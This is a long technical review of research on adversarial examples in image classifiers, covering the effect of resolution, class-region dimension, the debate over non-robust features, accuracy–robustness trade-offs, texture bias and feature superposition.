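Comparing MNIST with ImageNet cannot show whether dimension matters, because the two datasets differ in many other ways. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead shrank high-resolution pictures to several sizes and trained separate networks at each size. They used three datasets, none of them ImageNet. VegSeed has photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 has photographs of 30 dishes. For ResynthDB, the task is to identify which of ten AI image generators made each picture.

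They first checked whether the images spread as widely as the cube theorem needs. For each class, they calculated the volume of the smallest box around its images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary. For VegSeed, the geometric mean of the box's side lengths was about 0.45 at 32 by 32 pixels and only 0.05 at 96 by 96. Even at 32 by 32, the cube theorem would guarantee adversarial examples only for changes of about 129 grey levels per value, half the full range.

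The boxes are probably too small. To get enough images for the calculation, the researchers made 100 altered copies of each of the 300 photographs in a VegSeed class, and new photographs of the same seeds would often fall outside the box. But the correction would have to be huge to make the theorem useful at the perturbation sizes attackers use.

In 2023 Pal, Sulam and Vidal proved that a robust classifier can exist when each class occupies a small enough volume and the classes are well separated. Judging by the boxes, the first condition becomes easier to meet as resolution rises, yet the networks became easier to fool.

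Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks, covering four designs and four kinds of training or defence. The table shows the perturbation needed to fool the most robust network at each resolution on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The figures are root-mean-square changes per pixel value, converted to grey levels.

| Dataset | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
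|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

From the smallest image size to the largest, the change per value fell by a factor of 2.4 to 4.7, depending on the dataset. For images spread evenly through the cube, the L2 norm of the necessary perturbation stays the same as the resolution rises, so the change per value should fall by a factor of 6.25. For images enlarged by copying pixels, the best classifier's change per value should not fall at all. The results for real pictures are between these two geometric predictions, which seems reasonable because a larger photograph contains some new detail and a lot of repetition.

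Although the change per value fell as resolution increased, the total change rose. The L2 norm of the perturbation grew from about 2.0 to 5.2 on Food-30 and from 2.9 to 4.6 on VegSeed. Whether a network becomes easier to fool at higher resolution therefore depends on the measure. The change per value is closer to what a person could notice, so its fall still matters for invisible attacks.

Targeting a chosen class also took proportionally less extra change as the number of pixels grew. On VegSeed, the mean squared change for a targeted attack was 3.8 times that of an untargeted one at 64 pixels and 2.3 times at 400. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues had proved that this ratio should shrink as the dimension grows, but only under the same assumptions about spread that their boxes contradict.

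They don't settle what causes the trend, which could be the geometry, the pictures or the design of the networks. The sharpest fall was on ResynthDB, and they suggest that resolution may matter most when a network must rely on weak cues, such as the faint traces an image generator leaves. If so, the trend is partly a result of what the networks learn.

### The set of images a network accepts

The theorems ask how photographs spread through pixel space. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, ask instead how the images that a network accepts as members of a class spread through it. They define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class c as

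{ x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > p₀ }

where D is the number of pixel values and p₀ is a confidence threshold, 0.9 for CIFAR-10 and 0.8 for ImageNet. The set includes every picture that the network confidently assigns to the class, whether or not a person would agree. Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images for "starfish" would belong to it along with photographs of starfish.

To sample from this set, they start from an image of noise, with every pixel value drawn at random between 0 and 1. They follow the gradient that raises the probability of the class, clip the values back to the valid range after each step, and stop when the confidence passes the threshold. Repeating this from new noise gives many images.

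They measure the dimension of the collection with the participation ratio. It uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the images along their principal directions:

dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If one direction dominates, it is close to 1.

In an undefended ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the regions for nine classes had an average dimension of more than 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, while real photographs of one class had a dimension of about 20. For an undefended network on CIFAR-10, the dimension was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a network's region for each class fills so much of pixel space that every image lies close to every class, and that this causes adversarial examples.

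They support the step from dimension to distance with a simplified model. Suppose the class region is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in the cube. The expected squared distance from a random image to it is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's half-axes. The first term covers the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Two random pixel values differ by 1/6 on average when squared, and the ellipsoid cannot reduce that difference in those directions. The second term is the distance left over in the other d directions when the image lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge. As d approaches D, the first term shrinks to nothing.

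The model also predicts that networks with higher robust accuracy should have class regions of lower dimension. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to above 70% at 8/255, and found that the dimension fell from about 3,060 to about 250 for the most robust ones. ImageNet networks with a clean accuracy of at least 70% showed the same trend, and the distance from random noise to the class region grew as the region's dimension fell. Images sampled from the undefended ImageNet networks looked like static, while those from the most robust networks began to show textures and parts of objects.

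### What sampling from noise measures

The measured dimension may reflect the starting images more than the class region. Pure noise varies equally in all D directions. If a network is easy to fool, following the gradient changes the noise only slightly before the confidence passes the threshold, so the final images are still almost pure noise and have almost the same dimension.

The measurements fit this suspicion. For N samples of pure noise in D dimensions, the participation ratio is about D/(1 + D/N). With a million samples, this gives 3,063 on CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 on ImageNet, nearly the same as the values for the undefended networks. A control by Salvatore and colleagues also fits it. They sampled images that CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, accepted as showing a string of random letters. The dimension of this set was indistinguishable from that of the set accepted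 as "a photo of a bedroom".

They checked part of this by starting from photographs instead of noise. For the CIFAR-10 "truck" class, distances to the class region were slightly shorter from photographs than from noise, and the two sets of distances were strongly correlated. This supports using noise in place of photographs to measure distance, but not to measure dimension. A tiny change to a photograph leaves its main features in place, so if the collection for an undefended network were made from photographs of other classes, its dimension would presumably be close to that of the photographs.

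Calling the result a dimension is also mathematically problematic, because the participation ratio measures how evenly the sampled images spread, not the dimension of the class region. A network's confidence changes continuously with the pixels, so if one image passes the threshold, so do all images within some small distance of it. The class region therefore has all 150,528 dimensions for any network, however robust.

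The distance formula does not account for ImageNet's invisible perturbations either. With d = 130,000, its first term alone gives a distance of about 58, while a perturbation limit of 4/255 allows at most 6.1. The formula could give a distance that small only if d were above 150,300. Salvatore and colleagues present their ImageNet value of d as a lower bound, so the formula could still be right, but their measurement does not confirm it.

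The experiment shows that almost any noise image, not only a photograph, is close to images that an undefended network confidently assigns to each tested class. This agrees with the sphere argument's prediction. But the short distance produces the high measured dimension, so the dimension can't independently explain the short distance.

The correlation with robust accuracy has the same problem. If a network resists small changes, the gradient has to alter the noise more before the image counts as a member of the class, and larger alterations towards the same class make the samples more alike. Robustness would then lower the measured dimension, even if dimension had no effect on robustness. Finding out which causes which would require reducing the dimension directly, without training the network on attacks, and checking whether robust accuracy rises. Salvatore and colleagues compared existing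 networks, none of which was trained to reduce the dimension. One of them has a robust accuracy of 43% on CIFAR-10, yet its region for "frog" still has a measured dimension of 3,016 out of 3,072.

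## The view that classifiers learn real but fragile patterns

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that an adversarial perturbation often contains information relevant to the task, whereas the linear and geometric accounts treat it as irrelevant. On their view, photographs of frogs share faint patterns that photographs of dogs lack, and a network that uses these patterns classifies new photographs better. An attacker who adds the frog patterns to a picture of a dog gives the network real evidence for "frog", and that answer looks absurd only because people can't see the evidence.

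Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor a tail or a pair of ears over an invisible pattern that predicts the label equally well. Using both is therefore correct by the standard of the task. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a human phenomenon because the judgment that a small change to the pixels should not matter comes from people.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

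Their definitions cover a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the object looks. For convenience, f is scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Writing E for the average over all images and their labels:

- A feature is useful if E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, so that it tends to have the same sign as the label.
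- A useful feature is robust if E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, where δ is any perturbation within the budget. It still points to the right label after an attacker has done the worst.
- A useful feature is non-robust if it fails the robustness condition for every γ ≥ 0, so that an attack can reverse its link with the label.

Suppose each input consists of two numbers. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. After rescaling, the first has a usefulness of 0.71 and the second 0.89. If an attacker can change the input by up to an L2 distance of 0.2, the usefulness of the first falls to 0.57 and that of the second to −0.89, so only the first is robust.

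The most accurate classifier for this task gives the second number 40 times the weight of the first. It is right 98.7% of the time on clean inputs and 9% under attack. A classifier that uses only the first number is right 84% of the time on clean inputs and 79% under attack. In Tanay and Griffin's terms, the more accurate boundary is tilted by 83 degrees, but here the tilt comes from the data, not from overfitting. Ilyas and colleagues studied problems of this kind, in which both classes follow bell curves, and proved that for a fixed total variance, an attack does the least damage when the data vary equally in every direction.

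### Taking the fragile patterns out of the training set

Nobody can list the features in a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used a trained network to select them. They worked mainly with CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and built a new training set in these steps:

1. Train a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which discourages it from using non-robust features. Let g(x) be the numbers in its last layer before the logits.
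2. For each training image x, pick another training image at random and change its pixels by gradient descent until its g values nearly match those of x.
3. Give the result the label of x.

The random starting image may leave traces, but these are unrelated to the new label. The features that predict the label should mostly be those that the adversarially trained network uses. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary ResNet-50 in step 1. The table gives accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test images.

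| Training method and images | No attack | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with the adversarially trained network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy at a budget of 0.25 from 4.5% to 48.2%. The design of the network and the dimension of pixel space stayed the same, so neither alone easily explains the network's fragility. The rebuilt images still gave much less protection than adversarial training, partly because the new network was trained on rebuilt images but tested on ordinary photographs. On rebuilt test images, its robust accuracy was 62.5%.

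The protection also depends on the attack. Ilyas and colleagues tried projected gradient descent with up to 2,500 steps and Carlini and Wagner's loss, and neither lowered the figure by more than two points. But Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found only limited robustness against AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

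The rebuilt images suggest that non-robust features make networks fragile. To find out whether such features are enough for classifying normal photographs, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set in which, to a person, every label looks wrong:

1. Take a training image of class y and choose a wrong class t.
2. Perturb the image with projected gradient descent until an ordinary ResNet-50 classifies it as t, keeping the change too small to notice.
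3. Store the perturbed image with the label t.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

They chose t either at random or as the next class in the list. With the second method, every picture of a dog in CIFAR-10 has the label "frog".

They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which keeps 203 of ImageNet's thousand classes and merges them into nine: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect, so a network trained on it never has to tell one breed of terrier from another. The L2 limits were 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet, each equivalent to a root-mean-square change of about two grey levels per value.

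| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, with a random wrong label | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, with the next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10%. Because 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes are dog breeds, a network that always answered "dog" would score 58% if the test set, like ImageNet, has equal numbers of images per class. But neither way of relabelling encourages that answer. Random relabelling makes the labels about equally common, and shifting each label to the next class leaves no picture of a dog labelled "dog".

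The shifted labels are the harder test, because a network that learned what dogs look like from these images would call a real dog a frog. On CIFAR-10, the new network gave the correct label to 43.7% of the test photographs and the shifted label to only 16.2%, so it had relied more on the invisible patterns than on the visible objects. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the new network gave the correct label to only 5.8% of the photographs and the shifted label to 65.5%.

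The experiment is strong evidence that the perturbations contain patterns that predict the class. If the perturbations had merely pushed images across a badly placed boundary, a new network could not have learned from them to classify real photographs. The same patterns might explain why adversarial examples transfer, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar patterns.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

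In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published a set of comments on these experiments. The most direct challenge was from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, who made adversarial examples that seem to contain no useful feature of the target class. His attack on a network f also uses ten other networks with the same design but different random starting weights. Each step lowers

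loss of f for the wrong class t + average loss of the ten others for the correct class y

so the perturbation has to fool f while the other ten still see the original object.

On CIFAR-10, with an L2 budget of 2.5, the attack produced the chosen wrong class on f in 99.3% of cases. The same images produced that class on a newly trained network in only 1.7%, compared with 82.5% for ordinary projected gradient descent. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with shifted labels:

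| Attack used to make the training images | Correct label | Shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Ordinary, L-infinity (8/255) | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity (8/255) | 2.5% | 75.9% |

New networks trained on his images learned to match the visible objects with their wrong labels and learned almost nothing else. With the ordinary attack and the L-infinity budget, the new network gave the shifted label more often than the correct one, so whether a network relies more on invisible patterns than on visible objects depends on the attack and its budget.

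Nakkiran also built a task that has no fragile patterns to learn. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them, including those with wrong labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to change its classification of almost every test image. When training stopped after one pass through the data, the network was robust. So overfitting can create adversarial examples by itself, as Tanay and Griffin had suspected.

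Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who ran the original experiments, replied in *Discussion and Author Responses*. They accepted Nakkiran's results and said they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that repairing a network's defects will therefore not remove the weakness. This claim is more modest than their original paper's title suggests, and the evidence supports it well. It leaves open how much of an ImageNet network's fragility comes from useful patterns.

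### The other comments

With random labels, a perturbation might slightly strengthen a robust feature. If a picture of a dog receives the label "cat", the attack may make it look a little more like a cat, and a network could learn from this over many images. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that robust features account for at least 23.5 points of an accuracy of 88%, which matches the figure for Restricted ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had introduced the shifted labels for this reason. With shifted labels, the robust features strongly indicate the original class, and a small perturbation can't reverse them.

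The definition of a non-robust feature also drew criticism. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh built one by adding a useless, fragile feature to a useful, robust one. The sum meets the definition, although its fragile part predicts nothing. Nakkiran called the definition vacuous, because every dataset has non-robust features in this sense. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that it is too loose, but pointed out that Goh's mixtures could not have produced their results. An attack would change only the useless part, and a network trained on the shifted labels would learn to link the robust part with the wrong class.

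Eric Wallace suggested that the relabelled images merely pass on what the first network knew, a process called distillation. He showed that a network can learn something useful from another network's mistakes even without adversarial perturbations. Engstrom and colleagues answered that distilled features could help with real photographs only if they were already useful. The experiment also worked when the new network had a different design, which rules out the possibility that it simply copied the first network's weights.

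Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer gave another example of networks learning from patterns that mean nothing to people. They trained networks on only the high-frequency part of images, the finest pixel-to-pixel variation, and these networks could still classify correctly. They also argued for studying many kinds of robustness, not just resistance to small perturbations, and Engstrom and colleagues agreed.

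Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, accept the relabelling result but explain it differently. They propose that a perturbation activates many useful features that overlap with the target inside the network. Training on such images would then teach a new network something real, even if no faint pattern in the photographs predicts the target class.

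### Whether the patterns help in other kinds of learning

Li and colleagues asked whether non-robust features are useful outside ordinary classification. They used Ilyas and colleagues' first procedure to build training sets from either robust or non-robust features. They then trained networks on these sets with three methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning teaches a network to recognise two altered copies of one image as the same, masked image modelling teaches it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion modelling teaches it to remove noise. To test what each network had learned, they trained a linear classifier on the network's internal outputs and compared the classifier's accuracy with the accuracy the same method reached on natural images.

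Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning rather than "real" features. On Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class dataset of small images, ordinary supervised training on non-robust features reached 64.5% of its accuracy on natural images, while a diffusion model reached only 14.1%. With robust features, the figures were 88.0% and 86.1%. On CIFAR-10, every method reached at least 79% of its natural-image accuracy with robust features, but one fell to 31% with non-robust features.

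This weakens the idea that these patterns are as much a part of a frog as its legs, though it doesn't contradict the original definition, which requires only that a feature predict the label. But the way Li and colleagues obtained the patterns may exaggerate the difference. They took the patterns from a supervised network, so any that only other methods use would be missing. They also started from random noise, and when Ilyas and colleagues did the same on CIFAR-10, the accuracy of even supervised training on non-robust features fell from 87.7% to 45.6%.

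### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

If fragile patterns predict the label, giving them up should cost accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task where this cost is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has d + 1 numbers:

- x₁ equals y with probability p = 0.95, and −y otherwise.
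- Each of x₂, …, x_{d+1} comes from a bell curve with average ηy and standard deviation 1, where η can be as small as 3/√d.

For an input the size of an ImageNet photograph, η is about 0.008, so each of these numbers alone is almost pure noise. But their average has a standard deviation of 1/√d, and its expected value is three standard deviations from zero on the correct side. A classifier that predicts the label from the sign of the average is right more than 99% of the time.

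An attacker who moves every number by 2η, or about 0.015, shifts this average from ηy to −ηy, and the classifier is then right less than 1% of the time. The same attack barely changes x₁, which is always +1 or −1. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument uses the same arithmetic, except that here the many small weights are the best possible ones for the task.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can escape the conflict. If its clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against this attack is at most

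p/(1 − p) × δ = 19δ

A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only x₁ has 95% clean and robust accuracy.

The attack makes the weak numbers look exactly as they would for the opposite label. An attacked input with a correct x₁ then looks the same as an unaltered input of the other class with a wrong x₁. Such unaltered inputs make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 99% accuracy must classify most of them correctly, which requires giving the weak numbers more weight than x₁. It therefore misclassifies most attacked inputs. More training data would not help, because the two kinds of input are identical.

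ImageNet may not resemble this task. The proof depends on the robust evidence being wrong in 5% of cases, but people recognise most photographs without using any invisible patterns. A classifier that is both accurate and robust may therefore exist for many of the classes. Tsipras and colleagues respond that networks outscore people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore. Ilyas and colleagues describe a task in which a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but ordinary training still finds a fragile one.

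On ImageNet, accuracy and robustness seem most likely to conflict when a network must tell similar classes apart. Su and colleagues found that more accurate networks tended to be fooled by smaller perturbations. They suggest that greater sensitivity to the differences between dog breeds raises accuracy but also makes a network easier to fool. Restricted ImageNet removes these fine distinctions, so results from it may understate the trade-off on the full thousand classes.

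### Texture and shape

Networks also rely on patterns that people can see but would not normally use to name an object. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested this with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the texture of another. One image has the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, and ResNet-50 labelled it "Indian elephant" with 63.9% confidence.

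They made 1,280 such images from 16 broad categories and showed them to four ImageNet networks and ten people. The table covers only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The ImageNet task seems to encourage reliance on texture. A modified ResNet-50 that can use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, without information about how they fit together, still reached a top-5 accuracy of 70.0%, compared with 92.9% for the normal version. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time.

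Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute that conclusion. In the repainted images, the texture often carried colours and pieces of outline from its source, and it covered the background as well as the object. The people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time from 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories. They cut each picture into 9 or 36 squares and shuffled them to disturb its overall or local shape. They removed texture with a filter that preserved edges, and colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified the altered pictures. The table shows how much of their accuracy on the original photographs they kept.

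| | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP, a vision transformer trained with text | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

They concluded that the basic ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear, and that better training reduces this reliance. But the comparison is uneven because, by their own measures, the smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 squares left less than a fifth of the shape. Removing the rest of the texture might have hurt the network much more. Both groups of researchers agree that ordinary ImageNet networks depend more on small local details than people do, and they disagree mainly about whether to call those details texture.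 Work on the supposed bias continues. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (2026), for example, presents a method for measuring and increasing reliance on shape.

### Why texture is not the same as fragility

Texture is different from the fragile patterns that adversarial examples exploit, and it can be a robust feature under Ilyas and colleagues' definition. The wrinkles of elephant skin differ from their surroundings by many grey levels, so erasing them or painting them onto a cat requires a visible change. A classifier that responded only to wrinkles of that strength would make odd mistakes but still withstand perturbations of up to 4/255.

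A network that recognises shapes can also be fragile, for instance if it detects an outline by adding up thousands of pixel values with small weights. Its fragility depends on how strongly its output responds to a small change in the pixels, whatever people would call the pattern it detects.

Adding the repainted photographs to the ordinary training set made ResNet-50 more resistant to visible damage, lowering its error score on a benchmark of 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur and fog, from 76.7 to 69.3. But nobody chose these corruptions to fool a particular network, so resisting them, like resisting random noise, is little evidence of resistance to adversarial perturbations.

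The networks in the earlier attack experiments also show no consistent link between choosing shape and being hard to fool. AlexNet chose shape more often than VGG-16 or GoogLeNet. It was easier to fool than VGG-16 in one test, but CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet, was harder to fool than GoogLeNet in another.

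## The view that networks pack too many features together

Ilyas and colleagues traced adversarial examples to faint patterns in the photographs that predict the class. Another view puts the cause inside the network. A layer may detect useful features but store more of them than it has neurons, so that activity in one feature looks like activity in others. Researchers had speculated about this effect, called superposition, for some years before Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated it in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They also proposed a link with adversarial examples.

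### More features than dimensions

A layer with m units outputs m numbers, which define a point in m-dimensional space. Elhage and colleagues treat a feature, such as a floppy ear, as a direction in that space. The layer's output is the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by the feature's strength. At most m directions can be at right angles to one another in m dimensions, so a layer that keeps its features fully separate can hold at most m of them.

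A layer can store more features than it has neurons if few of them are present at once. For example, it can store two features in a single number, one as a positive value and the other as a negative value. Applying a ReLU to the number recovers the first feature, and applying a ReLU to its negative recovers the second. This fails only when both features are present and partly cancel. If each occurs independently in one image in 100, both occur in one image in 10,000. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that the error of this method approaches zero as the features become rarer, while a purely linear readout always misses at least half of each feature's variance.

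Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so the measured value of one feature includes 31% of its neighbour's strength. A network can suppress small amounts of this interference by subtracting a constant before the ReLU.

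### How the leaks add up

Write aᵢ for the strength of feature i and vᵢ for its direction, with every direction of length 1. The layer's output is h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, and the network reads feature j by taking the dot product of h with vⱼ:

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i other than j

Interference is the sum of what the other features add to the network's reading of one feature. It is zero if all the features' directions are at right angles, and it stays small on ordinary images because most features have zero strength. An attacker can alter an image so that many of these strengths are slightly different from zero, each with the sign that pushes the reading the desired way.

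Three features in two dimensions are enough to show this. Suppose the directions are (0.6, 0.8) for "terrier", (1, 0) for "barbershop" and (0.6, −0.8) for "pier". Barbershop overlaps with each of the others by 0.6, and terrier overlaps with pier by −0.28. The network answers with the feature that has the highest reading, so the terrier's lead over the barbershop is

0.4 × terrier − 0.4 × barbershop − 0.88 × pier

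An attacker who may change each strength by 0.24 lowers the terrier and raises the other two.

| | Terrier | Barbershop | Pier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength before | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading before | 1 | 0.60 | −0.28 |
| Strength after | 0.76 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Reading after | 0.837 | 0.840 | 0.171 |

The network now classifies the image as "barbershop", although the terrier feature is still three times as strong as any other feature in the picture. More than half of the shift came from the pier feature, which is unrelated to either class. If the three directions had been perpendicular, the attacker would have had to change the terrier and barbershop features by 0.5 each, making them equally strong.

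Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that the last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions. The class directions therefore cannot all be perpendicular, but the overlap this forces is small, about 0.03 for a typical pair. If an attacker could nudge the other 999 classes by 0.01 each, all in the most harmful direction, overlaps of that size would raise one class's score by about 0.31. Nudges with random signs would change it by about 0.01. This is the same arithmetic as in the linear view, with features in place of pixels. However, a real attacker controls only the pixels and may not be able to move all these features independently.

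### Changing superposition in toy models

Elhage and colleagues tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability, using attacks with an L2 norm of up to 10% of the average input's. As superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable, and vulnerability closely tracked the number of features stored per dimension. More training data would not remove the problem, because superposition is the best solution to the task even with unlimited data.

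Gorton and Lewis extended these experiments to networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. They trained 30 such networks, varying how often each feature appeared in the data from 100% to 10% of the time. The rarer the features, the more of them a network stored and the more an attack increased its error. However, vulnerability dipped when the features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions, perhaps because only one other feature then interferes with each.

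They then reversed the experiment by training networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. When features were equally rare, these networks stored fewer of them per dimension than ordinary networks did and were harder to attack. In one comparison, the average overlap between features was twice as large in the ordinary network. The robust networks often resisted attacks better than expected from their number of features, so the arrangement of the features' directions probably also matters.

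These results are good evidence of cause and effect in the toy networks. Making features rarer also changes the data, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this change should make attacks harder, because fewer ReLUs are active. The comparison between robust and ordinary networks avoids this problem because it uses equally rare features for both. However, the networks only reproduce their inputs, so an attack succeeds by making the reproduction less accurate rather than by changing a class.

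Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same design to connect superposition with non-robust features, but made 30 of the 100 features 30 times as strong as the other 70. The network trained on attacked inputs dropped exactly the 70 faint features at all four levels of rarity, while an ordinary network kept all 100 at the two highest levels. This is not very surprising, since the attack's budget was several times the maximum strength of a faint feature. Some superposition remained because the 30 strong features still had to share 20 dimensions.

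### Looking for superposition in ImageNet networks

Researchers choose the features in a toy network, but nobody has a list of the features in a ResNet. Gorton and Lewis therefore used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn a long list of candidate features and rebuild a layer's output from only a few of them at a time. The more features a layer packs together, the less accurately an autoencoder should rebuild its output.

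Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, one undefended and three trained against L2 attacks with budgets of 1, 3 and 5. The autoencoders could use 8, 16 or 32 features at a time, and at each limit they rebuilt the outputs of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and write that they know of no other change that could explain it. Another possible explanation is that a few strong features dominate a robust network's output. An autoencoder could then rebuild most of the output accurately, however much the weaker features overlapped.

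They also counted active features in 100,000 clean and attacked images. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 features on average and images attacked with projected gradient descent activated 351, an increase that the leaks should produce. But images attacked with a single gradient step activated only 128, and in the test by Dong and colleagues, one such step made ResNet18 misclassify almost every photograph. If the step was similarly effective here, an attack can fool the network without activating many extra features. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs might also need more features to describe any unusual output, whether or not leaks caused it.

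Stevinson and colleagues ran a related check on a CLIP vision transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs. They took successful adversarial examples and replaced one layer's output with an autoencoder's reconstruction. The network still misclassified 98% to 99% of the images when they did this at an early or middle layer, and 89% at the last layer. The features that autoencoders find are therefore enough to preserve most of the attack's effect, although this does not show that the attack depends on those features overlapping.

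Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, reached a conflicting result with another measure. They calculate each feature's share pᵢ of the total activity in an autoencoder, and define the effective number of features as

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

F, the effective number of features, is 100 when 100 features are equally active and close to 1 when one feature dominates. Dividing F by the number of units gives a measure of superposition. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced F by up to half in the early layers but raised it up to fourfold in the deep ones. If networks became robust only through reduced superposition, F should have fallen in every layer.

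Across their experiments, F tended to rise when the network was large for its task and to fall when the task was hard or the network small. Separating a thousand classes is much harder for a ResNet-18 than separating ten, so Gorton and Lewis's ImageNet result may not contradict this pattern. Bereska and colleagues warn that the autoencoder's settings affect the count, which makes it more reliable for comparing networks than as a literal number of features. Still, their result makes it hard to maintain that robustness generally comes from less superposition.

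### Predicting the best perturbation

Stevinson and colleagues studied the last layer, where the weights that compute each logit give that class's direction, so they didn't need autoencoders. They began with an artificial task with k classes. Each input contains several numbers per class, mostly zeros, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. The network compresses the input x into m dimensions, h = Wₑx, and computes each logit as z_c = w_c · h. When m is smaller than k, the classes must share dimensions.

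For an attack that turns class j into class t, they derive the best perturbation δ of a given L2 norm. The perturbation changes h by Wₑδ, so it changes the target's lead by

(w_t − w_j) · Wₑδ

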